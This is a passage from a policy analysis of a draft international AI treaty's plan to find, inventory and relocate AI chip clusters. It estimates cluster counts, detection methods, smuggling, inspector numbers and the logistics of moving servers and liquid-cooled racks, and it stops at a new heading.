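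Capacity is also becoming more concentrated in the largest sites. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while the world's total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year. A program that started later would probably leave a larger share of capacity in place, but it would not necessarily have fewer chips to move, because small owners are still buying.

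### Faster chips bring more clusters under the rule

The draft covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold that stays fixed as chips improve. Two eight-chip H100 servers do not exceed it. Nvidia rates the newer B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each B200 counts as about 2.27 H100s. A single server of eight B200s comes to 18.2 H100-equivalents and is a covered cluster on its own. So are eight of Google's latest TPUs, at 2.3 H100-equivalents each.

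A university group that replaced one H100 server with one B200 server would come under the treaty without adding a chip. If every owner of H100s did the same, the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7 suggests that the number of covered clusters would rise by nearly 80% (a factor of 2.27^0.7).

The memory limit that MIRI added in April 2026 has a similar effect on some older chips. Nvidia's H20, the slowed-down model for China, counts as 0.15 H100s but has 96 gigabytes of memory. If only speed counted, an owner could keep 106 H20s without reaching the threshold, but the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes allows only 13.

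Upgrading to faster chips will also let some clusters stay where they are, because they will gain enough computing power to leave the range that has to move, even if they add no racks. Fifty-five B200 servers provide 1,000 H100-equivalents, and 550 provide 10,000.

### The rule for mid-size sites

The draft requires clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents to move and lets sites above 10,000 stay, but it leaves unclear what happens to those in between. Its timetable has authorities monitoring all clusters above 1,000 by the tenth day. It schedules relocation for the smaller clusters and allows for some of those above 10,000 to move gradually away from population centers. It mentions no move for the mid-size sites, which suggests that they would stay, at least at first, though the technical agency could later order countries to consolidate further.

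Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. With an exponent of 0.7, the number of AI sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents is comparable, at about 510, though cameras and permanent inspectors would make each site more demanding to monitor. Including the mid-size sites raises the total to about 2,600, which would require a much larger inspectorate, but not an absurd one. Including the small clusters as well raises it to nearly 48,000. Moving the small clusters is easier to justify than moving the mid-size ones, because the alternative is to monitor 45,000 rooms that hold an average of 97 H100-equivalents each.

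Governments could also leave the small clusters alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies its verification methods to clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, and suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. Almost no small owner would then have to give up a server. The paper counts chips spread over many locations as one cluster, so scattering a large cluster would not exempt it. MIRI's lower threshold gives more protection against hidden training runs, but it is also the reason for nearly all of the moving.

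### Three versions of the program

The draft leaves enough open that governments could run three quite different programs under it. The estimates apply the Pareto shares to the projected stock of 53 million H100-equivalents and assume that chips awaiting installation will go to the same mix of sites as the rest. Small clusters probably contain mostly H100s and older chips, so the estimates count each chip there as one H100-equivalent and each chip elsewhere as 1.6, the average for the whole stock (53 million ÷ about 33 million chips).

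**Version A: moving only clusters under 1,000.** This is the least that the draft's appendix requires. At 8% of capacity, these clusters hold 4.4 million H100-equivalents, assumed to be 4.4 million chips. That is more than four reference batches, or about 550,000 eight-chip servers from 45,000 places. The low case is 2.3 million chips and the high case is 10 million.

**Version B also clears mid-size and mixed-use sites.** The sites between 1,000 and 10,000 hold 6.1 million H100-equivalents. At 1.6 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 3.8 million chips. Adding the chips from version A brings the total to 8.2 million.

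Mixed-use sites, where AI chips share a facility with unrelated computers, are harder to estimate because there is no worldwide count of them. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the biggest campuses, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed 1 gigawatt, of which about 500 megawatts is for AI. If a fifth of the capacity in sites above 10,000 were in mixed facilities and had to leave, another 42.5 × 0.2 ÷ 1.6 = 5.3 million chips would have to move, for a total of 13.5 million.

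The fifth is only an assumption, and a sensible government would try to bring it close to zero. An operator could declare the AI halls a separate facility, with their own entrance and cameras, or move the ordinary servers out instead. At a campus like Columbus, where AI and ordinary servers each account for about half of the power, moving the ordinary servers might be no easier than moving the AI chips, but it would not interrupt any AI service.

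**Version C gathers everything into a few dozen very large campuses.** This would make the chips easiest to watch or switch off, and the draft's clause on further consolidation would allow it. Suppose the 40 largest sites stay and take in everything else. With an exponent of 0.7, they already hold 43% of the capacity, so the other 57%, or about 30 million H100-equivalents, has to move. Small clusters hold 4.4 million of these, counted at one chip per H100-equivalent, and the other 25.8 million correspond to 16.1 million chips, so about 20 million chips would have to move in total.

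Epoch AI's data support a figure of this size without relying on the Pareto curve. The 99 sites in the data hold 46% of operating capacity, so even if all of them kept their chips, the other 54% would have to move.

| Version | Share of capacity moved | H100-equivalents moved | Chips moved | Low to high case (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clusters under 1,000 | 8% | 4.4 million | 4.4 million | 2–10 million |
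| B: A plus mid-size sites | 20% | 10.5 million | 8.2 million | 5–16 million |
| B with a fifth of large-site capacity in mixed use | 36% | 19 million | 13.5 million | 11–20 million |
| C: everything into 40 campuses | 57% | 30 million | 20 million | 18–26 million |

Some of these chips would not have to come out of a rack, because 21 to 38% of the projected stock would not yet be running. This helps most in version C, where suppliers could send most new chips meant for other sites to one of the 40 campuses instead. It probably helps less in version A, because small clusters are likely to contain more old hardware.

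The versions also put very different demands on the receiving sites. If the chips go only to sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, version A adds 4.4 million to the 42.5 million already there, an increase of about 10%. In version C, the 40 campuses would hold an average of 1.3 million H100-equivalents each (53 million ÷ 40), and only Colossus 2 is that large today.

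## Finding the chips

Two searches would have to run at once. Each government would look for the covered clusters in its own country, and the other governments would check that it had not overlooked or hidden any. The domestic search is easier, because a government can order its own companies to open their books and their server rooms. Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods for both searches at several cluster sizes. For the domestic search, their ratings are:

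| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents and up | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Sales records | strong | strong | partial | partial |
| Inspections | strong | strong | strong | partial |
| Interviews | strong | strong | strong | partial |
| Satellite and aerial images | strong | partial | – | – |
| Electricity data | partial | – | – | – |
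| Buy-back and storage programs | – | partial | strong | strong |
| Black-market monitoring | – | partial | strong | strong |
| Sting operations | – | – | strong | strong |
| Location tracking by firmware | – | – | partial | partial |
| Whistleblowers | partial | partial | partial | partial |

The ratings are informed guesses. Nobody has run a search like this for AI chips, so there is no data on how many clusters each method finds.

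### From the largest sites to the smallest

Mandatory reporting would probably locate most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, since a few large companies own most of them and are unlikely to be able to keep one secret. Chips might still be moved before anyone counts them, so Scher and colleagues want officials at the major data centers on the first day, with aerial surveillance for suspicious traffic.

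Electricity data can help inspectors find undeclared sites. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Inspectors could visit every place with unusually high power use, including the aluminum smelters and desalination plants that use about as much as a large data center. Scher and colleagues rate this method higher for foreign governments than for domestic ones. Power data are also less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments can share them more freely.

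A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about a megawatt. At that size, electricity data are no longer useful and satellite images help only partly, so investigators would turn to sales records and interviews. They would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, then compare the buyers with the owners who had reported. They would also interview the vendors, cooling technicians and construction crews who worked on the buildings. Interviews can reveal sites that a company left out of its declaration, but they depend on many people having worked on the site, and a very small cluster may have needed only one or two technicians.

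Inspectors can easily recognize a large data center once inside, but they need an address first, so inspections mostly confirm existing suspicions. Addresses are hard to find for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which amount to between three and a dozen H100 servers in an ordinary building. For these, Scher and colleagues rely on owners to come forward, and they expect that buy-backs and cheap electricity could account for a large part of the domestic effort. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

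Buying back all the chips in clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost $132 billion at the mid-2025 price (4.4 million × $30,000). If half the owners sold, at half that price, the cost would be $33 billion.

The ratings change when a foreign government does the checking. Sting operations are ruled out because running one in another country would violate its sovereignty. Whistleblowers go from partly useful to very useful at every size, because some of the people working on a secret state project may object to it. Foreign inspectors could also spot-check sales records, which might reveal a classified government program if it had bought its chips through ordinary channels.

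### MIRI's schedule

The appendix sets a deadline for each size of cluster. The table adds the number of clusters and the share of world capacity that each deadline would cover. Both are calculated from the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7 and the projected stock of 53 million H100-equivalents.

| Deadline | Clusters covered | Time for the smallest of them to reach 10^24 operations | Cumulative number of clusters | Cumulative share of capacity |
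|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | above 10,000 | 1.2 days | 510 | 80% |
| Day 10 | above 1,000 | 12 days | 2,600 | 92% |
| Day 100 | above 100 | 117 days | 13,200 | 97% |
| Year 2 | above 16 | 2 years | 47,600 | 100% |

These dates are Scher and colleagues' own judgment, and they closely match the third column. For example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 12 days to complete a training run of the size the draft bans, and the deadline for finding it is day 10. The schedule therefore shows how soon authorities would have to find clusters of each size to prevent a banned run, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon they could find them.

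The first two deadlines are plausible only with preparation. Scher and colleagues assume that governments will already be monitoring their clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents when the agreement takes effect on day 1, which means a long search must come first. The assumption is reasonable for the large American sites, since their owners are few and well known.

The period from day 10 to day 100 looks harder. Authorities would have to find about 10,600 clusters in 90 days, or 118 a day, and most would belong to organizations that had never dealt with an arms inspector. After day 100 the pace would fall to about 55 a day (34,400 clusters in 630 days).

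The two-year deadline is only partly compatible with the 120 days that Article V allows. Owners must report clusters of all sizes from the first day, so a government could file a complete register by day 120 based on their reports, then spend the rest of the two years looking for owners who had not reported. But it could not have moved all the small clusters by day 120 if it was still searching for some of them.

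### How Epoch AI finds and sizes a data center

The best public test of the satellite method is Epoch AI's database of data centers, which covers an estimated 46% of operating capacity. The researchers use commercial satellite images and public documents, and they work through each site in roughly this order:

1. **Get a lead.** News, company announcements, social media and other databases supply an owner and an approximate place, often just a county. Work on one site can turn up others. While studying a Meta data center in Ohio, the researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.
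2. **Find the building.** They scan free, low-resolution images for newly cleared land and then look more closely. In Madison County, Mississippi, they recognized an Amazon site because its buildings matched an Amazon data center in Indiana.
3. **Rule out warehouses and factories.** An AI data center usually has cooling units on the roof or along the walls, a row of diesel backup generators and a substation. A factory may have one or two of these features but seldom all three.
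4. **Measure the cooling.** They count the cooling units and their fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of products, gives the heat that each unit can remove.
5. **Convert cooling to power.** IT power is the capacity per unit times the number of units, divided by an allowance for heat from sources other than the computers. Multiplying IT power by a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, or 1.4 for other operators, gives the facility's total power.
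6. **Convert power to chips.** They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier, then divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
7. **Check against permits.** Backup generators pollute, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their capacity. Permit files sometimes include blueprints as well.

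A Google site in Omaha shows how well the fourth step can work. From the site's seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, the model calculates a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, each 3 gallons per minute carries away 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow implies a capacity of 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 212 megawatts.

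For the sixth step, suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and its owner has been buying Nvidia's B300. Each chip draws 1,400 watts, and the rest of the equipment multiplies that by about 1.74. The site then holds 100 million ÷ (1,400 × 1.74) = 41,000 chips, or 103,000 H100-equivalents at about 2.5 per chip.

The researchers' cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures they had for comparison. This range somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same figures. They also estimate that their figures for a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which is a better guide to the method's accuracy at new sites. Larger errors happen when they misidentify the equipment. They first mistook the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far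 too much for a building of that size.

An estimate that is off by 40% would be accurate enough for inspectors deciding where to go, but not for an inventory. Satellite images can show that a building probably holds 40,000 chips, but inspectors would have to count them inside to find out whether 500 were missing.

### The gap below 100 megawatts

Epoch AI warns that its database misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. Current Nvidia and Google chips draw 400 to 550 watts per H100-equivalent, or 0.70 to 0.96 kilowatts with the factor of 1.74. If the 100 megawatts are total facility power, the number of H100-equivalents is:

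- at least 100,000 kilowatts ÷ (0.96 × 1.4) = about 75,000;
- at most 100,000 kilowatts ÷ (0.70 × 1.2) = about 120,000.

Scher and colleagues believe intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw only 8 to 13 megawatts. The best public database becomes patchy below about 100,000. It matters a good deal whether Scher and colleagues are right, because an estimated 23% of the world's capacity, or 12 million H100-equivalents, is at about 420 sites between these two sizes.

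Much of the gap probably comes from Epoch AI's priorities. Its researchers put the largest sites first, concentrate on the United States and generally leave out data centers that opened before 2024. They have found some sites well below 100 megawatts, so the method can find sites that small. An intelligence service could search a whole country systematically, with better images, intercepted communications and informants. It could also start years before a treaty took effect.

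But some of the gap may come from the buildings themselves. A 10-megawatt AI site can look like an ordinary data center of the same size, and ordinary data centers are far more common at 10 megawatts than at 500, so it is hard to tell which ones contain AI chips. Even large buildings can be hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external cooling, though one building can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

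Scher and colleagues offer no demonstration for their figure of 10,000, and an intelligence service that had one would presumably keep it secret. This hardly matters for sites whose owners cooperate, because a declaration is enough, but it does matter when a government hides a site. The draft's other tool for that case is the challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another country's request. The agreement's Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China as its members, has to approve each inspection by consensus. No country has to accept more than 20 a year, which is enough to follow up good leads but far too few to search hundreds of buildings.

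### What sales records miss

A sales record shows who bought a chip from the maker. The chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The maker may not know about the later sales. CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters and owners notify the US government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes hands abroad. Under such a rule, investigators could follow a chip past its first buyer.

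Smuggling into China shows how large the gap can get. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In physical chips, the median is 466,000, almost half of the reference batch.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. The first estimate, with a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, starts from indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rest on thin evidence. For the first, the researchers had to assume what share of smuggling is detected. They used a range of 10% to 80%, with a central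 value of 25% that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two public allegations account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of known cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

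Megaspeed is the more instructive case for an inventory. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, or 37%, are unaccounted for. Comparing the import records with the count on site revealed the shortfall but not the chips' location, which nobody has established publicly. Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none went to China. The researchers put the missing chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Working as one cluster, that many could reach the compute threshold for the draft's training ban in about two and a half hours.

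Other records can sometimes show where the chips went. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace restricted chips to likely users, including universities. This suggests that the Chinese government could find many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to. It would have access to the dealers and the customers, and selling these chips is not a crime in China. A buyer might still hesitate to register chips that an American court could treat as contraband, so an amnesty would probably help.

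Sales records are more useful for finding chips that nobody has installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import. Satellites and electricity meters would not reveal chips in a warehouse, but shipping and customs papers would.

### Location checks in 2026

AI chips lacked location tracking when Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, but it has begun to appear. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that smaller cloud companies based outside the United States must use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also send people to check sites after delivery, as Udinmwen (2026)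 reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia's location verification tool relies partly on timing a chip's replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because networks also cause delays. The accuracy is about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That requires timing replies to within about a third of a millisecond (64 kilometers there and back ÷ 200 kilometers per millisecond).

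This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is what export officials need. A treaty register needs to record each chip's building and room, and 20 miles can cover every data center in a city. The tool also covers only about 0.3% of the world's projected stock of AI chips so far. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it runs on more than 100,000 GPUs.

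CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check and found that only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, Tavenner writes. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. They still recommend inspections as a follow-up. For consolidation, timed replies would be most useful after the first count, as a low-cost alarm when a registered chip leaves its city or stops responding.

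The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location check. Senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defense bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking.

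The bill would do less for a treaty inventory than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several kinds of check, including periodic audits. Rehman objects that inspections only work if they come at random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise move chips before the auditors arrive. The requirement also applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would add nothing to the register for the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

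### Inspectors and site visits

Nobody has published an estimate of how many inspectors the small clusters would need. A rough one can start from these assumptions:

- There are 45,000 clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents.
- Each needs two visits, one to count and seal the chips and one to watch their removal.
- For every four clusters, inspectors make one extra visit because of a false lead or a count that doesn't match.
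- Inspectors work in pairs, and each pair makes four visits a week. Counting a dozen servers takes a few hours, but travel and paperwork take up most of a day.

Inspecting 45,000 small clusters, at an average of 2.25 visits each, takes about 101,000 visits. A pair of inspectors can make 68 visits in 120 days, so the program needs about 1,490 pairs, or 3,000 inspectors. Most of the uncertainty is in the number of clusters. An exponent of 0.6 gives about 21,000 small clusters and 1,400 inspectors, while 0.85 gives about 125,000 and 8,200.

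MIRI's slower schedule would need far fewer inspectors. If removals kept pace with discoveries, the 10,600 clusters due between day 10 and day 100 would require about 920 inspectors, and the remaining 34,400, spread over the rest of the two years, would require about 430.

Arms control has no precedent for 101,000 visits; inspectors under the START I nuclear treaty made hundreds in its first few years. The work would be more like a tax audit or a fire inspection, and domestic officials could do nearly all of it. Scher and colleagues want international inspectors to accompany only the major transfers. If foreign inspectors joined one visit in ten, about 300 of them would be enough for the 120-day version.

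Governments would have to borrow staff even for the domestic search. In the United States, the obvious agency for the work is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, but an increase of that size would not provide thousands of new inspectors within months.

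The large sites need fewer visits, but they need permanent inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At the same rate, the 510 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1,000 inspectors. If the 2,100 mid-size sites also stayed where they are, the number would rise to 5,200, though cameras could replace some of the inspectors.

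Within the first year, leaving the small clusters in place would take more inspection work than removing them, unless cameras or location checks became reliable enough to replace most of the visits. The average small cluster has 97 H100-equivalents and could exceed the training ban in about 120 days, so inspectors would have to visit at least three times a year to catch a banned run before it finished. That is 135,000 visits a year. If a pair of inspectors makes 184 visits in a 46-week working year, this requires about 1,470 permanent inspectors. Counting and removing the chips takes 3,000 inspectors four months, or about 1,000 inspector-years, and requires no return visits.

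## Removing, packing and transporting the hardware

After inspectors count and seal a cluster, a crew has to take it apart. If governments moved only the clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents (version A), crews would mostly handle air-cooled servers with eight chips each, which they can unplug and ship much like other heavy computers. Clearing the mid-size sites, or gathering everything into 40 campuses, would add many liquid-cooled racks that weigh as much as a car.

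### An eight-chip server

Before disconnecting the hardware, the owner has to finish or stop the running jobs, find other machines for any service that people depend on, and copy out the data. For a small owner, copying may take longer than everything else. A university lab with 100 terabytes on its servers needs about 22 hours to send them over a 10-gigabit connection (800 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion per second = 80,000 seconds) and nine days over a 1-gigabit one.

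The owner then erases the drives. Deleting the key is enough for a drive that encrypts everything it stores, and takes seconds, while overwriting an older drive can take hours. An owner who trusts neither method can remove the drives and carry them separately.

Technicians should record serial numbers while the server is still running, because software can then read each chip's number without anyone opening the case. The list made for the treaty's register can also travel with the server as its custody record.

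After shutdown, the technicians label and unplug the cables and slide the server onto a lift. According to NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, the company's eight-chip server, the DGX H100, weighs 130 kilograms. It ships alone on a pallet, in a corrugated box that takes up 0.71 by 1.18 meters of floor and brings the weight to 191 kilograms. Many owners will have thrown the box away, so someone would have to make 125,000 replacements for the reference batch before the program began.

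At the other end, the building needs a loading dock or the truck needs a liftgate. NVIDIA asks for a secure receiving room separate from the data hall, with a clear route from the dock. Staff unpack the servers in that room and leave the cardboard and shrink-wrap there. A purpose-built data center has all this, but a hospital with three servers on an upper floor may not, and the crew there would depend on the freight elevator.

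### A liquid-cooled rack

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips in 18 compute trays, and nine switch trays that connect the chips. The server maker HPE lists its version as almost 2.5 meters tall and about 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) when full of coolant. Its self-encrypting drives can be erased quickly, but the coolant has to be drained.

Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* sets out the procedure for a single tray:

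1. A trained technician powers the tray off, disconnects it, slides it onto a lift and covers the connectors at the back.
2. The technician attaches a drain hose to one coolant port and an air compressor to the other, then blows air through at 25 psi for about five minutes, until the coolant stops flowing.
3. The technician immediately fills the tray with nitrogen, also to 25 psi, and ties on a tag with the pressure, the time, the type of coolant and a name.
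4. The tray goes into a plastic bag with a tamper label, then into a cushioned carton. A pallet takes up to four.

On arrival, another technician checks the tag and retests the pressure, according to Lenovo's instructions for installing a tray. A large drop would suggest a leak. Draining also protects the hardware from cold. In its guide to the whole rack, Lenovo allows storage and transport at −40 to 70°C under nitrogen, but only 10 to 70°C with the usual water-and-glycol coolant inside. An undrained rack in an unheated truck would be below that minimum for much of the winter.

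A crew can also drain the rack and move it in one piece. Racks leave the factory this way, so the equipment for moving them exists. HPE, for example, sells a ramp for rolling racks of this type out of their crates. If a floor or elevator can't take the weight, the crew can remove the trays first. The 18 compute trays weigh 29 kilograms each and the 9 switch trays weigh 17 kilograms each, so removing them all makes the rack 675 kilograms lighter.

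### Systems that do not split well

A server with eight H100s is a complete machine, so a site can ship half of its servers one week and keep the other half running, at least on smaller jobs.

A GB300 compute tray, by contrast, depends on the rest of its rack. Four cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack connect every chip to every switch tray. A compute tray shipped alone would have four chips and none of the switches. The crew can pack the trays separately, but all 27 compute and switch trays have to reach the same room, along with the cabinet, before the machine works as designed.

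Google's TPU pods have the same problem on a larger scale. Google wires each TPU directly to its neighbors in a grid that spans many racks. In Ironwood, Google's 2025 generation, a pod has up to 9,216 chips in racks of 64. A crew could move a pod rack by rack and run part of it as a smaller grid, but jobs that needed the full pod would have to wait until every rack had arrived. This would rarely matter in version A, since Google keeps nearly all its TPUs at large sites, but it would matter in version C, where some of those sites would close.

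### Weight and truckloads

The reference batch of 125,000 NVIDIA servers, at 130.45 kilograms each, weighs 16,300 tonnes unpacked and 23,900 tonnes boxed and on pallets. If the batch used a lighter eight-chip server from Lenovo, at 103 kilograms each, it would weigh 12,900 tonnes unpacked.

Trucks would run out of floor space long before they reached their weight limit. A long American trailer is about 16 meters by 2.5 meters inside, enough for 44 boxes in a single layer. A reasonable load is 40, which leaves some room for switches and cables. That load weighs 7.6 tonnes, against a limit of around 20, and the batch needs 125,000 ÷ 40 = 3,125 truckloads. If the boxes could safely be stacked two high, the batch would need half as many.

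Newer hardware needs far fewer trucks for the same computing capacity. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, a GB300 rack counts as 180 H100s, so about 5,600 racks match the reference batch. The table assumes that a crated rack weighs 1.8 tonnes and that a trailer carries 11 of them.

| | H100 servers | GB300 racks of equal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 125,000 | 5,600 |
| Weight without packaging | 16,300 tonnes | 8,300 tonnes |
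| Truckloads | 3,125 | about 510 |
| H100-equivalents per truckload | 320 | 1,980 |
| Value per truckload | $9.6 million (chips only) | $41 million |

The value of the racks uses the rough price of $3.7 million that ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, gives for the older GB200 version.

The average small cluster has 97 H100-equivalents, or about 12 servers, so most trucks would need three or four stops to fill up. If each truck spends two days collecting servers and two days driving to the receiving site and back, the batch of 3,125 truckloads takes 3,125 × 4 = 12,500 truck-days, or 139 trucks working for 90 days. Version A, with 550,000 servers, would need about 610 trucks over the same period. For comparison, the United States alone has around two million heavy-truck drivers.

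Manufacturers delivered about 2.5 million chips a quarter in 2025 and, on the earlier projection, may now be delivering up to 4.5 million. At those rates, the freight industry already moves the equivalent of the reference batch every 20 to 37 days, often across an ocean.

### Air freight

Most chips would not need to be moved by air, because each country would consolidate its own clusters. Air freight would be useful for islands, countries with no suitable receiving site, and owners who need to move their chips quickly.

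If a large freighter carries 100 tonnes, the whole packed batch would fill about 240 flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that AI-related goods made up 7% of air cargo volume in 2025 and 53.5% of its value. Assuming that the world's airlines carry around 70 million tonnes a year, 7% is 4.9 million tonnes, or 13,400 tonnes a day. Airlines therefore already carry more than the batch's weight in AI-related goods every two days, although these goods include memory chips and storage as well as servers.

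Space could still be hard to find on some routes. DHL reports that in the year to September 2026, demand for air freight from Asia rose 10%, capacity grew only 3%, and rates rose 26%. The shortage is in freighters. A consultant quoted in the Journal of Commerce (2026) says that e-commerce and data-center cargo compete for the same type of capacity out of Asia. An upright GB300 rack needs a freighter's main deck because the hold of a passenger jet is only about 1.6 meters high, but boxed H100 servers fit in either. If a tenth of the batch had to fly, it would need 24 freighter flights, which would be expensive at current rates but hardly a reason to delay the program.

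### Technicians

Labor is harder to estimate because nobody publishes the hours it takes to remove an AI server. Suppose the job takes three technician-hours per server, including labeling, packing and a share of the network switches. Twelve servers would take 36 technician-hours, or a day and a half for a crew of three. With half a day of travel, the crew would spend two days per site, or six technician-days.

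At 97 chips per site, the reference batch comes from about 10,300 sites. At six technician-days per site, the work takes about 62,000 technician-days. Finishing in 90 days with weekends off (64 working days) requires about 970 technicians. Version A, with 45,000 sites, needs 4,200 technicians, or about 7,400 if each server takes six hours instead of three.

Spreading the servers over many small sites would increase the labor by only about two thirds. The batch would take roughly 50,000 technician-days to clear from sites of 1,000 chips each. If it were spread over 41,700 sites of three servers each, a crew of two could clear one site a day, including travel, for a total of about 83,000 technician-days.

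On these assumptions, the batch needs seven technicians for every truck, and technicians are much scarcer than trucks. Version A's 4.4 million chips equal one to nearly two quarters' worth of new shipments. Removing them within a quarter would at least double the number of chips the world's data-center crews normally handle in that time, not counting reinstallation. A freeze on new construction would free some of those crews. Without a freeze, the program would have to bid against hyperscalers for them.

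The totals overstate the shortage for air-cooled servers, because many owners already employ someone who can shut down a server and unplug it, and general movers could do much of the lifting. For liquid-cooled racks, Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* reserve service work for technicians the company has certified, or for people who have the full technical information and accept responsibility for the result. Each crew also needs a lift, an air compressor, a pump, nitrogen and hoses that fit. If four such technicians can drain, disconnect and crate a rack in half a day, 5,600 racks would take only 11,200 technician-days, far fewer than the equivalent H100 servers would need, but general movers can't do this work.

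### Twitter's Sacramento servers

The fastest large move on record, which is also a cautionary example, began in December 2022, when Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, decided to empty the company's data center in Sacramento, California, and send the servers to Portland, Oregon. In Walter Isaacson's account in his biography of Musk, staff expected contractors to lift the floor panels with suction cups, and others to then crawl underneath and disconnect the power cables and earthquake restraints. Musk instead pried up the floor with a security guard's pocket knife, according to an extract quoted by Gruber (2023).

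The specialist movers charged $200 an hour. Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* reports that Musk's team found a firm at a tenth of the price. Starting the day after Christmas, the firm's workers moved about 700 racks in three days. They used every available truck in Sacramento, Business Insider (2023) reports, and the remaining racks followed in January.

Twitter moved 233 racks a day out of one building. At NVIDIA's preferred density of four servers per rack, the reference batch would fill 31,250 racks, and ten sites working at Twitter's pace could clear them in 13 days. So unskilled movers can empty a building of air-cooled equipment very quickly if the owner accepts the risk. Twitter's move also shows that vehicles can run short in one city for a few days even when the country has plenty.

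Twitter saved much of the time by skipping steps. The movers did not wrap the servers, and because the wiping software did not work, the team left users' data on them and relied on padlocks on the trucks. The site was then unstable for two months. According to Futurism, Musk later called the shutdown a mistake and told Isaacson that Twitter's software had contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento. By that account, the trouble came mainly from software that depended on the old data center, and better packing would not have prevented it. An owner forced out of a server room at two weeks' notice could easily have the same problem on a smaller scale.

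### Planned moves

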